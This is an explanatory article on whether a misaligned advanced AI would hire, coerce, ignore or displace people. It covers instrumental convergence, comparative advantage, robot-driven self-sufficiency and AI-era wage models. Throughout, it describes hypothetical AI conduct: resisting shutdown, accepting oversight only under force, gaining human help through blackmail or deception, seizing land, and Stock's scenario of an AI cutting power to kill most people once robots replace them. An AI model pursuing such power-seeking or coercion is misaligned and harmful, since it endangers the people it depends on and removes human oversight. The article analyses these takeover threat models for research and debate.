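# Whether advanced AI would have reason to employ, coerce or ignore humans

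## What would it mean for an AI to have reason to employ, coerce or ignore people?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked how a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) with goals of its own would deal with people. It might gain most by hiring them, forcing them to work, leaving them alone, or taking over the land and energy they depend on. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have further reasons to treat them well, but this question concerns only the AI's advantage, and those reasons belong to a separate debate.

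A standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists this among the goals an artificial mind could have. In Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), making the paperclips creates a demand for zinc, which people own. We can also suppose that people can do useful work for the AI, such as mining the zinc and hauling it to the factory.

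The AI can pay people for zinc with money, services or computing power. It can use varying degrees of force, by seizing all the zinc at once, by taking a regular share as a tax and leaving people enough to keep producing, or by making them work under guard. It can leave people alone and find its zinc elsewhere. Or it can displace them by building its own mines, factories and power stations where they live.

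To an AI, leaving people alone and displacing them look alike, because neither involves dealing with people. For people, the difference is whether they keep the resources they live on. An AI can displace people without being hostile to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites physicist Stephen Hawking's remark about a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, though nobody in charge hates ants.

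### Instrumental reasons and misaligned goals

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps reach a further goal. In Bostrom's example, hardly anyone values filling in a tax return, but people with very different aims do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most of those aims. Saying that an AI "wants" zinc means only that it reliably acts to get zinc, because zinc is used to make paperclips, whether or not it has feelings.

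A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers, or people in general, want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The economic models mostly assume a far more drastic case, in which the AI gives human welfare no weight at all. That assumption is useful because it isolates the instrumental question, since such an AI would do things for people only when doing so served its own goals.

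According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could have a goal as narrow as making paperclips, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. Some philosophers expect instead that a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at certain moral truths. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats that expectation as contested, and adds that an AI might recognise such truths without acting on them. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximiser.

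### Why most goals favour getting resources

Even if an AI's final goal could be almost anything, some of its behaviour may be predictable. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. In an early statement of the idea, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) argues that most goals need matter, energy and computation, and that having more of these usually allows a better result. An AI that makes paperclips and one that counts grains of sand would therefore both have a use for power stations. Bostrom adds protecting the goal itself from change, and self-preservation,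 since an agent that continues to exist can keep working towards its goal.

Bostrom infers from the usefulness of these steps that intelligent agents are likely to take them. Thorstad objects to this inference. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own aims, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of others. An agent might not pursue something useful for its goals, or might pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish that agents would go that far. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also reaches a weaker result than full convergence. In Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards certain kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that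 preserve its desires. By contrast, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) doubts that moderate amounts of power would serve an open-ended goal as well as extreme amounts.

Thorstad's bank example works because the would-be robber has scruples. An AI that gives human welfare no weight lacks that particular restraint, so the objection bears more on whether anyone will build such an AI than on what it would do once built. But even the full convergence thesis would not settle how an AI treats people. It implies that the AI has a reason to get zinc, which the AI could do by buying it. Thompson suggests that "economizing" is itself a convergent step, because an AI with any goal gets further by using the method that takes the fewest resources. Which method that is depends on the circumstances.

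### Goals that can have enough

How much an AI would take also depends on whether its goal is satiable, meaning that it can be fully met. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a person's need for oxygen as an example. A diver short of air will fight for it, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling canisters. With an insatiable goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, more resources always help.

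According to the same page, most AIs would be insatiable. An AI is likely to have many preferences, and a single open-ended one would give it a use for any leftover resources. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as painting one particular car red, could use more resources to make sure that the paint is on and to defend the car against repainting. This reasoning holds for an agent that acts on every gain, however small. That real systems would pursue the last fraction of certainty in this way is an assumption, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats insatiable goals as a premise that could be false.

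An AI between these two always prefers more resources but gains less from each additional unit. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) compares the payment needed to secure its cooperation with the payment needed for an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount. If the proportional AI gives itself a 50% chance of seizing the universe, cooperation is the better bet only if it is paid more than half the universe. An AI whose utility from wealth *w*, in dollars, is 1 − e^(−0.01*w) would accept far less. Its utility keeps rising with wealth but never reaches 1, and about 394 dollars already brings it to 0.98. If this AI thinks people are 51% likely to pay and itself 50% likely to win, an offer of about 394 dollars is enough to buy its cooperation.

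That AI is still insatiable in the strict sense, since it always values another dollar. A small payment can buy it off only because rebellion might fail. If the AI were nearly certain to succeed, that payment would no longer be enough, as *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly warns that satisfying an AI's modest unintended wants may help for a time, but that such AIs would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

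### What people have that an AI could want

People could matter to an AI's plans in at least four ways. They can supply labour, and they hold resources such as zinc, land, electricity and computer chips. They can also give or withhold permission, which an AI would have reason to seek from a government that can cap its electricity or cut its internet access. Finally, they can interfere with its plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that people may threaten an AI's survival or its control of resources even when its assigned goal has nothing to do with them, and *If Anyone Builds It* adds that people could build a rival AI.

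An AI that wants people's labour has some reason to keep them alive and fit to work. Wanting their ore gives it no such reason, because ore is useful whether or not its owner survives. An AI has reason to pay for permission only while a refusal would have consequences. If it wants to prevent interference, it could keep people content or leave them unable to act, and that aim alone does not favour the gentler method. So even if an AI needed people's work for a long time, it might not respect their property or tolerate their power to switch it off.

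### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the options compare. One person lives on a plot of land, and the AI can use either the person's work or the plot, but not both. The person's willing work is worth 100 to the AI. Hiring costs 60 in wages and 10 in transaction costs, which cover finding, instructing, checking and paying the worker. Forced work is worth only 70, because an unwilling worker holds back effort and skill. The AI must also spend 20 on upkeep and 30 on guarding. Machines on the same plot would yield 45, minus the cost of removing the person.

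| Option | Yield | Cost | Net gain to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the person | 100 | 60 wage + 10 dealings | 30 |
| Force the person to work | 70 | 20 upkeep + 30 guarding | 20, before any retaliation |
| Leave the person alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put machines on the land | 45 | Removal | 45 minus the cost of removal |

If removal costs 20, machines bring in 25, which is 5 less than the 30 from hiring. If removal costs 10, they bring in 35, and the person loses the land. If removal still costs 20 but cheap surveillance cuts the cost of guarding from 30 to 10, force yields 40 and becomes the best choice. A one-in-ten chance that other people retaliate by destroying equipment worth 150 adds an expected loss of 15, which reduces the yield from force to 25, below hiring again. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats this kind of comparison as central,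 weighing what an AI expects from cooperation against what it expects from aggression, including aggression that fails.

The value of the person's help can also change. Suppose it drops from 100 to 60 because machines now do most of the same work. Hiring then loses 10, and force loses 20 if it still reduces the value by 30. The AI clears the land unless removal would cost more than 45, in which case it leaves the person alone. Leaving the person alone yields nothing, so the AI does it only when every other option would result in a loss. An AI that has already met a satiable goal is always in that position, because further gains are worth nothing to it but the costs remain.

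The person's welfare appears in the table only as a cost, through the wage and upkeep, and the AI's intelligence has no row of its own. Greater intelligence could make it cheaper to guard or remove people, or make machines more productive, but it could also lower the cost of dealing with a hired worker. The outcome depends on which of these changes is fastest.

### Better off than what?

Hiring a person may be the AI's best option without being good for that person. Whether it is good for them depends on what it is compared with, and Mohseni distinguishes two standards of comparison. The no-interaction baseline is how well off a party would be if the other did not exist. The disagreement point is how well off each party would be if bargaining failed, including any harm the other then did to it.

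Suppose the person in the example could live off the land at a level worth 50 if the AI never interacted with them. This is the no-interaction baseline. If talks fail, the AI will clear the land at a removal cost of 20 and gain 25 from its machines, leaving the person with 10. The person's disagreement point is therefore 10, and they would do better to accept any wage above that than to let talks fail. The AI can pay up to 65 before machines become the better choice. At a wage of 30, both sides do better than if talks failed, because the AI gains 60 instead of 25 and the person has 30 instead of 10. But the person is still 20 worse off than if the AI had never existed, even though both sides agreed and nobody carried out a threat. The wage would have to be above 50 for the person to end up better off than the no-interaction baseline.

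The person would do better with an outside option, which is the best a party can get by refusing a deal and turning elsewhere. If a rival employer offered 40, the lowest wage the person would accept would rise from 10 to 40, still less than the 50 the person had before the AI came. The person would gain more if clearing the land and forced labour were both unprofitable for the AI. Clearing the land would bring a loss if removal cost more than 45, but the AI could still use forced labour, which would bring it 20 before any retaliation. If guarding also cost more than 50 instead of 30, forced labour would bring a loss too, and the AI would have no reason to do either unless it had a reputation to keep up. The person could then refuse the deal and keep the 50, so any wage both sides would accept, from 50 to 90, would leave the person no worse off than before the AI came.

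Mohseni uses the world before AI as the baseline because the hope in question is that people will gain from living alongside AI. Mohseni does not claim that this baseline is the right standard of fairness.

### The main positions

Writers disagree about which of these situations people would face. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may keep well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient, since people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson thinks what matters most is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on what they own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hold that rights to make contracts and own property would make repeated trade between people and AIs possible, though their argument excludes the most capable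 AIs. Thompson argues that even an all-powerful AI with no concern for people would often gain more by taxing them or trading with them than by taking everything they have. Matthew Barnett maintains that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If Anyone Builds It predicts that people would probably die as a side effect of the AI's use of the Earth. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton believes an AI would refrain from replacing people only if it cared for them as a mother cares for her baby. Mohseni, whose survey of the debate includes several of these positions, concludes that exchange protects people only while the AI depends on what they supply or they can seriously harm its interests.

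## What would an AI need people for, and how long would the need last?

If Mohseni is right, whether an AI would employ, coerce or ignore people depends largely on what they provide to it and whether machines could provide it instead. An AI is software that runs on computer chips. On its own, it can't dig up copper, replace a failed power supply or sign a lease.

An AI would need people mostly for physical work. Data centres need technicians to swap broken parts and fix cooling systems. Power stations and grids need operators, repair crews and, in many cases, regular deliveries of fuel. Chips fail or fall behind newer ones, so an AI that wanted to keep going for decades, or to run more copies of itself, would need the whole industry that makes them.

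The rest of the dependence is legal. Land registries, courts and planning offices deal with people and companies, and companies act through human officers. So somebody has to own a data centre's site, sign its electricity contract, apply for its building permit and answer for any damage. A few willing people could do this for even a very large data centre, so the legal need gives an AI little reason to care what happens to everyone else. Better robots wouldn't remove this need, which would last as long as governments enforced the rules.

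In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient once it no longer depends on people and could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra imagines a plague that kills everybody. Self-sufficient systems would keep running and repair whatever broke, because they would have their own mines, factories and chip plants, and robots to operate them.

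### From a quartz mine to a working server

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz. Crews drill and blast the rock. Even at mines with driverless trucks, mechanics repair the trucks and crushers. An electric furnace heats the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, which leaves raw silicon. Workers tend the furnace and rebuild its lining when it wears out. A chemical plant purifies the silicon. Another plant melts it, pulls it into a single large crystal and slices the crystal into wafers.

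The chip factory is the most automated part of the chain. People rarely touch the wafers, which carriers on overhead rails move from machine to machine through hundreds of steps. But technicians clean and recalibrate the machines and replace worn parts, and engineers from the equipment makers install new machines. Each machine also has its own long supply chain for lenses, pumps, valves and gases.

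Other factories cut the wafers into chips, package the chips and test them. Assembly workers fit them into servers with boards, cables and cooling. Drivers deliver the servers to a building that electricians, pipefitters and concrete crews have built, and line workers connect the building to the grid. In 2026 people still do hands-on work at each of these stages, especially where the job differs each time, as in construction and repair.

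If people stopped doing any one of these jobs, no new servers would come into use, though existing ones might run until their parts or power failed. The workers also need food, housing, medical care and training, so the AI would depend on far more people than those on the sites. But many people have no part in this chain, even indirectly, and an AI's need for chips gives it no instrumental reason to look after them.

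### How an AI could get people to work for it

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways a misaligned AI could get people to work for it. The AI could pay ordinary employees or people willing to do illegal work, or promise people wealth, power, health or happiness. It could also persuade them through deception or appeals to morality or ideology, or coerce them with blackmail or physical threats. Payment needs no special powers, since AI agents can already hire people for errands through the website RentAHuman.

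Carlsmith also stresses the obstacles. An AI has to steal, invest or sell something to get money, and how much it can get depends on where it starts and who competes with it. It might hide behind a shell company or impersonate people, but laboratories and factories are hard to conceal. It could even gain power mainly by peaceful means, by selling valuable goods and services.

Other things equal, Carlsmith expects an AI to find automated infrastructure much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. A hired worker who learns what the work is for might resign or go to the police. So even an AI with plenty of willing workers would have a reason to automate besides any saving on wages, because fewer people could then refuse.

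### First directing people, then replacing them

Capable robots may take some time to arrive even after AI can do most office work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to automate mental work first, because it leaves plenty of records to learn from and avoids the practical difficulties of the physical world. They describe three stages that could follow. They write about the whole economy, which people might still control, but an AI with its own goals would also find physical work harder to automate than mental work.

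In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People on a building site or factory floor might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch the work and tell each person what to do next. It could also redesign whole production lines and coordinate many workers on one project. A great many people have manual jobs at this stage because their mental work has lost its value. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for manual work might rise, but they are less sure of this if many former office workers take the same jobs. They add that workers might have to give up some freedom for the extra output.

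They estimate that output could rise about tenfold in this stage, as a one-time gain. Better instructions roughly double what each worker produces, better management triples what firms produce, and the arrival of former office workers doubles the manual workforce. The estimate for instructions is based on studies in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. It assumes that an AI's advice could bring nearly everyone up to that level, although some of the gap may come from strength or practised skill that advice can't supply.

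In the second stage, robots take over physical work, gradually at first, until they do every manual task better than the best human worker. A large set of factories must together be able to make all the machines they contain, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many early robots would probably have a human shape, because most existing equipment is built for human bodies. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things to order. The reasoning is that small objects take less time to make.

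The second stage would end the need for human physical labor, so its speed matters most here. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that speed in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to run it.

- American manufacturing produced value in 2022 equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
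- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them in a hurry, raises that to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

The robots would then get cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. They suggest an upper limit of one doubling every few days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They call their work a rough research note, and in one passage they put the first doubling times at a few years instead of one. They also warn that a single type of equipment that stayed expensive could slow everything else.

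In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the researcher Damon Binder also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, using tables of what each industry buys from the others and assuming that labour is free. According to the Effective Altruism Forum repost of the interview (Moorhouse, 2026), Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The same limit applies to Davidson and Hadshar's figures. Both calculations start with robots that can already do all the work and estimate how fast they would multiply, not when anyone will build the first ones.

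### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year. At 9% a year, the total would double in about eight years, compared with one year in the estimates above. China's manufacturers have around 2 million, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

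These robots are programmable manipulators that move along three or more axes, typically arms that repeat a task at a fixed station. An arm that welds car doors can't take over from the technician who repairs it. Robots for work outside the factory are fewer. Almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025, and the largest group moves goods. Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates for irregular work. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) describes them as moving beyond prototypes, but they have yet to prove they can meet industry's requirements for speed, energy use and maintenance costs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoids had ever been made as of 2025.

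A self-expanding machine economy should also be visible in the industries that make robots and computers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek report little evidence of one in those supply chains. This is weak evidence about the future, because the change could come quickly once robots were good enough.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years. PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI* reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who took the other side in the Asterisk debate, expects it to take 50 years or more because robotics and self-driving cars have repeatedly taken longer than predicted. Software has advanced much faster than either, but the chip supply chain needs people mostly for manual work.

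### Why even poor robots could end the need

Trammell and Korinek give a reason to think the need for people would eventually end even if robots never improved. In one of their models, a firm can spend its capital on equipment for workers or on robots that replace them. When workers have little equipment, buying more is the better investment. As equipment accumulates, each additional piece adds less, while an additional worker to use it becomes more valuable and wages rise. Eventually a robot is worth building even if it is slow and expensive.

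The switch comes once capital per worker, K/L, passes a threshold:

K/L > α / (θ(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to equipment before there are any robots, and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace if spent on robots. Suppose that α is one third and a unit of capital is $100,000. If a $100,000 robot does only a tenth of one person's work, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds $500,000. If it does half a person's work, they start at $100,000. Less capable robots therefore delay the date when firms start building them but don't prevent it.

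The argument assumes that machines able to do all the work are possible at some price, and that capital keeps growing faster than the workforce. Under those assumptions, people may keep working after the threshold is passed. Firms in the model still use them alongside robots, but could get the same work from a machine at the same cost. People are then useful to an AI but not necessary, because it could replace them with some extra machines.

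An AI could stop needing human workers while most people still had jobs. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can make more machines without human help, while shops, hospitals and restaurants still need staff. Human customers would keep paying for those workers, but an AI that only wanted more machines would have no use for them.

### Would new tasks keep people necessary?

One argument that the need would last comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom Mohseni cites. Technology takes over old tasks but also creates new ones, and people may be better than machines at the new ones, at least at first. Mohseni accepts that if new tasks for people kept appearing, an AI might never become independent, meaning able to produce its full output with no human contribution. This contradicts Mohseni's assumption that independence grows with capability.

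Two centuries of machinery have not left people without work, which gives some support to the new-task argument. But those machines could not learn a new trade. An AI that learned unfamiliar work as quickly as a person could take on each new task as soon as it appeared, provided it also had a robot able to carry it out. The new-task argument is therefore strongest for physical work in the coming years or decades. New tasks will create a lasting need for people only if there is something people will always learn sooner or do better, and the fact that new tasks appear doesn't establish that there is.

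Trammell and Korinek report a different suggestion from Korinek's later work, that people may stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Horses are a partial precedent, since total spending on them has never approached zero even though motor vehicles took over most of their work. But people pay for riding because they enjoy it. The demand for human priests and footballers also comes from people, and an AI that gives human welfare no weight would not share it. Such an AI would have a reason to accept human oversight only while somebody could force it to.

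### Partners and servants

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an essay posted online, describes a symbiosis between people and a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to learn and grow. People would provide the AI with electricity, electronic components and new information, so it would try to keep them alive, and might step in to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The essay compares this with farming, in which people protect and feed the animals they eat instead of hunting them to extinction.

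The comparison supports only a claim about survival. One commenter replies that farmers starve battery hens to raise egg production and kill male chicks at birth because they will never lay. Another points out that once an AI eager to learn about people no longer depended on them for its survival, it might put them into awful situations because those were new. The case for symbiosis also depends on an AI needing people for electricity and components, but robots would supply those. The first commenter asks whether human company and repairs would be worth the danger that free people pose to an AI, especially one that had worked out how to repair itself with robots.

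Biology offers only limited support for the idea. Mohseni notes that partnerships between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Some of the most durable partnerships are also very unequal. Mitochondria, for example, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved into the nucleus of the host cell, which now controls them.

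The biophysicist Gregory Stock argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026) that an AI has no need to enslave people, because they already work long hours to build its server farms, power supplies and chip factories, and believe that the machines are there to serve them. They also mine rare earths, a job that Stock's imagined AI considers too messy for robots. Stock adds that an AI would rather live in space, which is cold and dry, and so would not compete with people for the Earth.

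This arrangement would be very good for the AI, but it would last only until the AI had a better option. Stock, who doesn't expect a catastrophe, describes one way it might end. People keep helping the AI for a hundred years, and in that time they build robots to run the factories and train them to do everything that people do. Once the robots can replace people, the AI no longer needs them. It switches itself off, along with everything that depends on it, and about 95% of people die within months. It then restarts with its equipment intact.

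The Sociable reports that a study from the research organisation RAND lists four things an AI would need before it could threaten humanity with extinction, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could take billions of years. On that view, an AI that still needed people would have a reason to wait, and could build robots in the meantime.

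Stock's account includes one use for people that could remain even after robots become cheap. People might serve as insurance against an unforeseen crisis, such as a fault that disabled every robot of the same design. An AI that took this risk seriously would have a reason to keep some people who knew how to repair machines by hand. It might need only a few thousand, and it could choose whom to keep.

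## Does comparative advantage guarantee people work in an economy run by AI?

An AI that could manage without people might still hire them if it gained by doing so. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything with less labour than the other. Some writers infer from this that people will always find work, however capable AI becomes.

In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each good, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine and they swap one for one, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160. Both end up with the same goods for less work. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, but it gives up more wine to make a unit of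 cloth than England does.

### Designs and deliveries

Suppose that in an hour an AI worker can make 100 designs or 100 deliveries, and a person can make 1 design or 10 deliveries. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one design for every delivery it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in deliveries.

If the AI trades the person half a design per delivery, the person can spend an hour making 10 deliveries and get 5 designs, instead of the 1 they could have made in that time. The AI uses the six minutes it would have spent on those deliveries to make 10 designs, gives the person 5 and keeps 5. Both are better off at any rate between a tenth of a design and one design per delivery, so the person could earn between 1 and 10 designs an hour.

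This range wouldn't change if the AI became ten times as fast at both jobs, because it would still give up one design for each delivery. The person loses out when the AI improves mainly at the person's own job. If the AI could make 500 deliveries an hour but still only 100 designs, it would give up a fifth of a design for each delivery, so it would offer at most 2 designs for the person's hour. At 1,000 deliveries an hour, the AI and the person would each give up a tenth of a design per delivery, and neither would gain from trade. Comparative advantage guarantees the person only what they could produce alone.

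### The assumptions behind the result

In Ricardo's model, each country has a fixed number of workers and secure property, so neither can seize the other's vineyards. Each is also free to refuse the deal and make its own cloth and wine. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on an online forum, describes a version without that freedom, in which a dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everybody there will make. The dictator still gets the most by assigning each country the work it is relatively better at. But the Portuguese gain only if the dictator wants them to, because their alternative is now death instead of supporting themselves.

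It is doubtful that the number of AI workers is fixed, because anyone with spare chips can run another copy. Suppose the land a person rents and the energy they buy could instead support one more AI worker making 100 designs an hour. If chips cost almost nothing, whoever runs that AI can pay nearly 100 designs an hour for the land and energy. The person can earn at most 10, so they are outbid. The theorem still holds, since the person still gives up fewer designs to make a delivery than the AI does, and both would gain from trading as long as the person could survive. But the theorem doesn't imply that 10 designs will buy an hour's food and shelter.

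A person who owned the plot could instead rent out most of it for many times what they had ever earned from deliveries, and live on the part they kept. Their income would then come from property and would last only as long as the AI respected their title to the land.

### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

Chips could also be expensive. If the extra AI worker's chips cost the equivalent of 95 designs an hour, it can bid only 5 for the land and energy, and the person can outbid it. Smith's (2024) case for human work, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, depends on this kind of scarcity. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But AI needs computing power (compute) and people don't, so a shortage of compute limits only AI.

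In Smith's example, an AI doctor can use some compute to provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would lose $1,000. The human doctor has no other work nearly as valuable to give up, and so keeps the job. Smith adds that human pay might even rise, because people in a very rich society would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

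Many readers objected that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which increases the demand for AI, so using AI for a lesser job always means giving up something valuable. This shows that human work keeps some value as long as AI is limited, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

Smith admits one exception, which is competition for energy. People and AI both need it, and AI's owners could bid up the price until people couldn't afford fuel or even food. If energy were the only limit on compute, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. Similar things have happened in markets before. Smith mentions farms that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

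Smith gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen. Governments would probably step in, and compute seems to depend on much more than energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. The second reason may hold only for a time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) points out that an economy can build more chips and chip factories, but not more land or minerals. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long while, and then to become ordinary capital as supply catches up. Land and energy, which people also need, would then matter more.

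The remaining option is government, and in a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith recommends laws to stop AI from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, objects that this is no longer an economic argument for human work, because it relies on politics to stop people from starving. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he lists losing that ownership among the things to worry about. Those profits pay for the $300 haircuts, and a misaligned AI that kept them would have no reason to spend them on haircuts.

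### When a person is too expensive even for free

The designs-and-deliveries example leaves out transaction costs. The AI saves six minutes by hiring the person for an hour, so if dealing with the person takes longer than six minutes, the AI is better off making the deliveries itself. The same reply to Smith argues that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to somebody.

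The reply adds that AI may make better use of the materials and equipment a job needs. Suppose a van costs 12 designs an hour. An AI that spends an hour on deliveries gives up 100 designs and pays for the van, so each of its 100 deliveries costs 1.12 designs. A person's 10 deliveries then bring in 11.2 designs, less than the van costs. Nobody would let that person drive it, even unpaid, and the person would earn more by making one design an hour by hand. If the van costs 6 designs an hour, each delivery costs 1.06 designs, and the person can earn up to 4.6 designs an hour.

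Another objection in the reply is that few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. Smith could answer that the AI surgeon's time might cost more than most patients could pay, but that doesn't address the cost of a slower human surgeon tying up an expensive operating theatre.

### What happened to the horses

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to people who expect trade to protect humanity. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic on comparative advantage but points out that it assumes everyone continues to exist. It did not imply that horses would be spared slaughter once cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. He applies the same reasoning to land, which may be worth more to a conqueror than the labour of the people on it, and to the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

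The United States had about 21.5 million horses and mules in 1900 and 26.5 million in 1915, according to figures reproduced in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007). The number then fell to 13.9 million in 1940, 7.6 million in 1950 and 3.1 million in 1960, 88% below the peak. The farm census in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* has almost the same number for 1950, and just under 3 million for 1959.

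Horse numbers fell because city land for stables and people's time to look after the animals had become scarce, and both earned more in other uses. Horses could still pull carts, and Smith notes that their feed had become cheaper. The fall took 45 years, longer than most horses live, so owners could have brought much of it about by breeding fewer animals. Before 1915, horse numbers were still growing even though cars were already on sale, so good years don't rule out a later decline.

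*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theorem never applied to horses, because they never agreed to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out, so their decline doesn't count against it. This is correct, but a horse that owned itself and no pasture would still have had to earn its hay, and by 1950 few could have. A horse with secure title to a good field would not have needed a job. Unlike horses, many people own land, and they can vote and fight to keep it. Those advantages come from property and power, so a person who has neither is in a position closer to the horse's.

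Horse numbers later recovered. A survey for the American Horse Council Foundation estimated 9.2 million in 2003, although Kilby warns that such surveys count differently from the old farm censuses. Most of the new horses were kept for recreation.

### What formal models predict for wages

The economists Korinek and Suh have modelled what happens to pay as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task that people can do. In their model, work consists of many small tasks of varying difficulty. At any moment, machines can do the easier tasks and only people can do the rest. Production needs every task, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

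Early automation raises wages in this model. Machines make the easy tasks cheap, so the economy can use more of the human ones. As fewer tasks remain for people, displaced workers crowd into them and each extra worker adds less. Workers stop earning more than machines once

K/L ≤ Φ / (1 − Φ)

K/L is capital per worker, measured so that one unit does as much as one worker on an automated task, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per worker, the limit comes at about 91% of tasks. In one of the paper's examples with that much capital, wages start to fall sharply when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and they have fallen by roughly 85% at the limit. Pay can therefore collapse while people still have work that no machine can do.

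Once automation passes the limit, an extra worker and an extra unit of capital are interchangeable, so they earn the same. More capital per worker raises the limit, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
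| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that full automation cuts wages to a little over a third of their initial level. When they give a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, a tenth of total income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, workers earn no more than machines, although some tasks still need a person.

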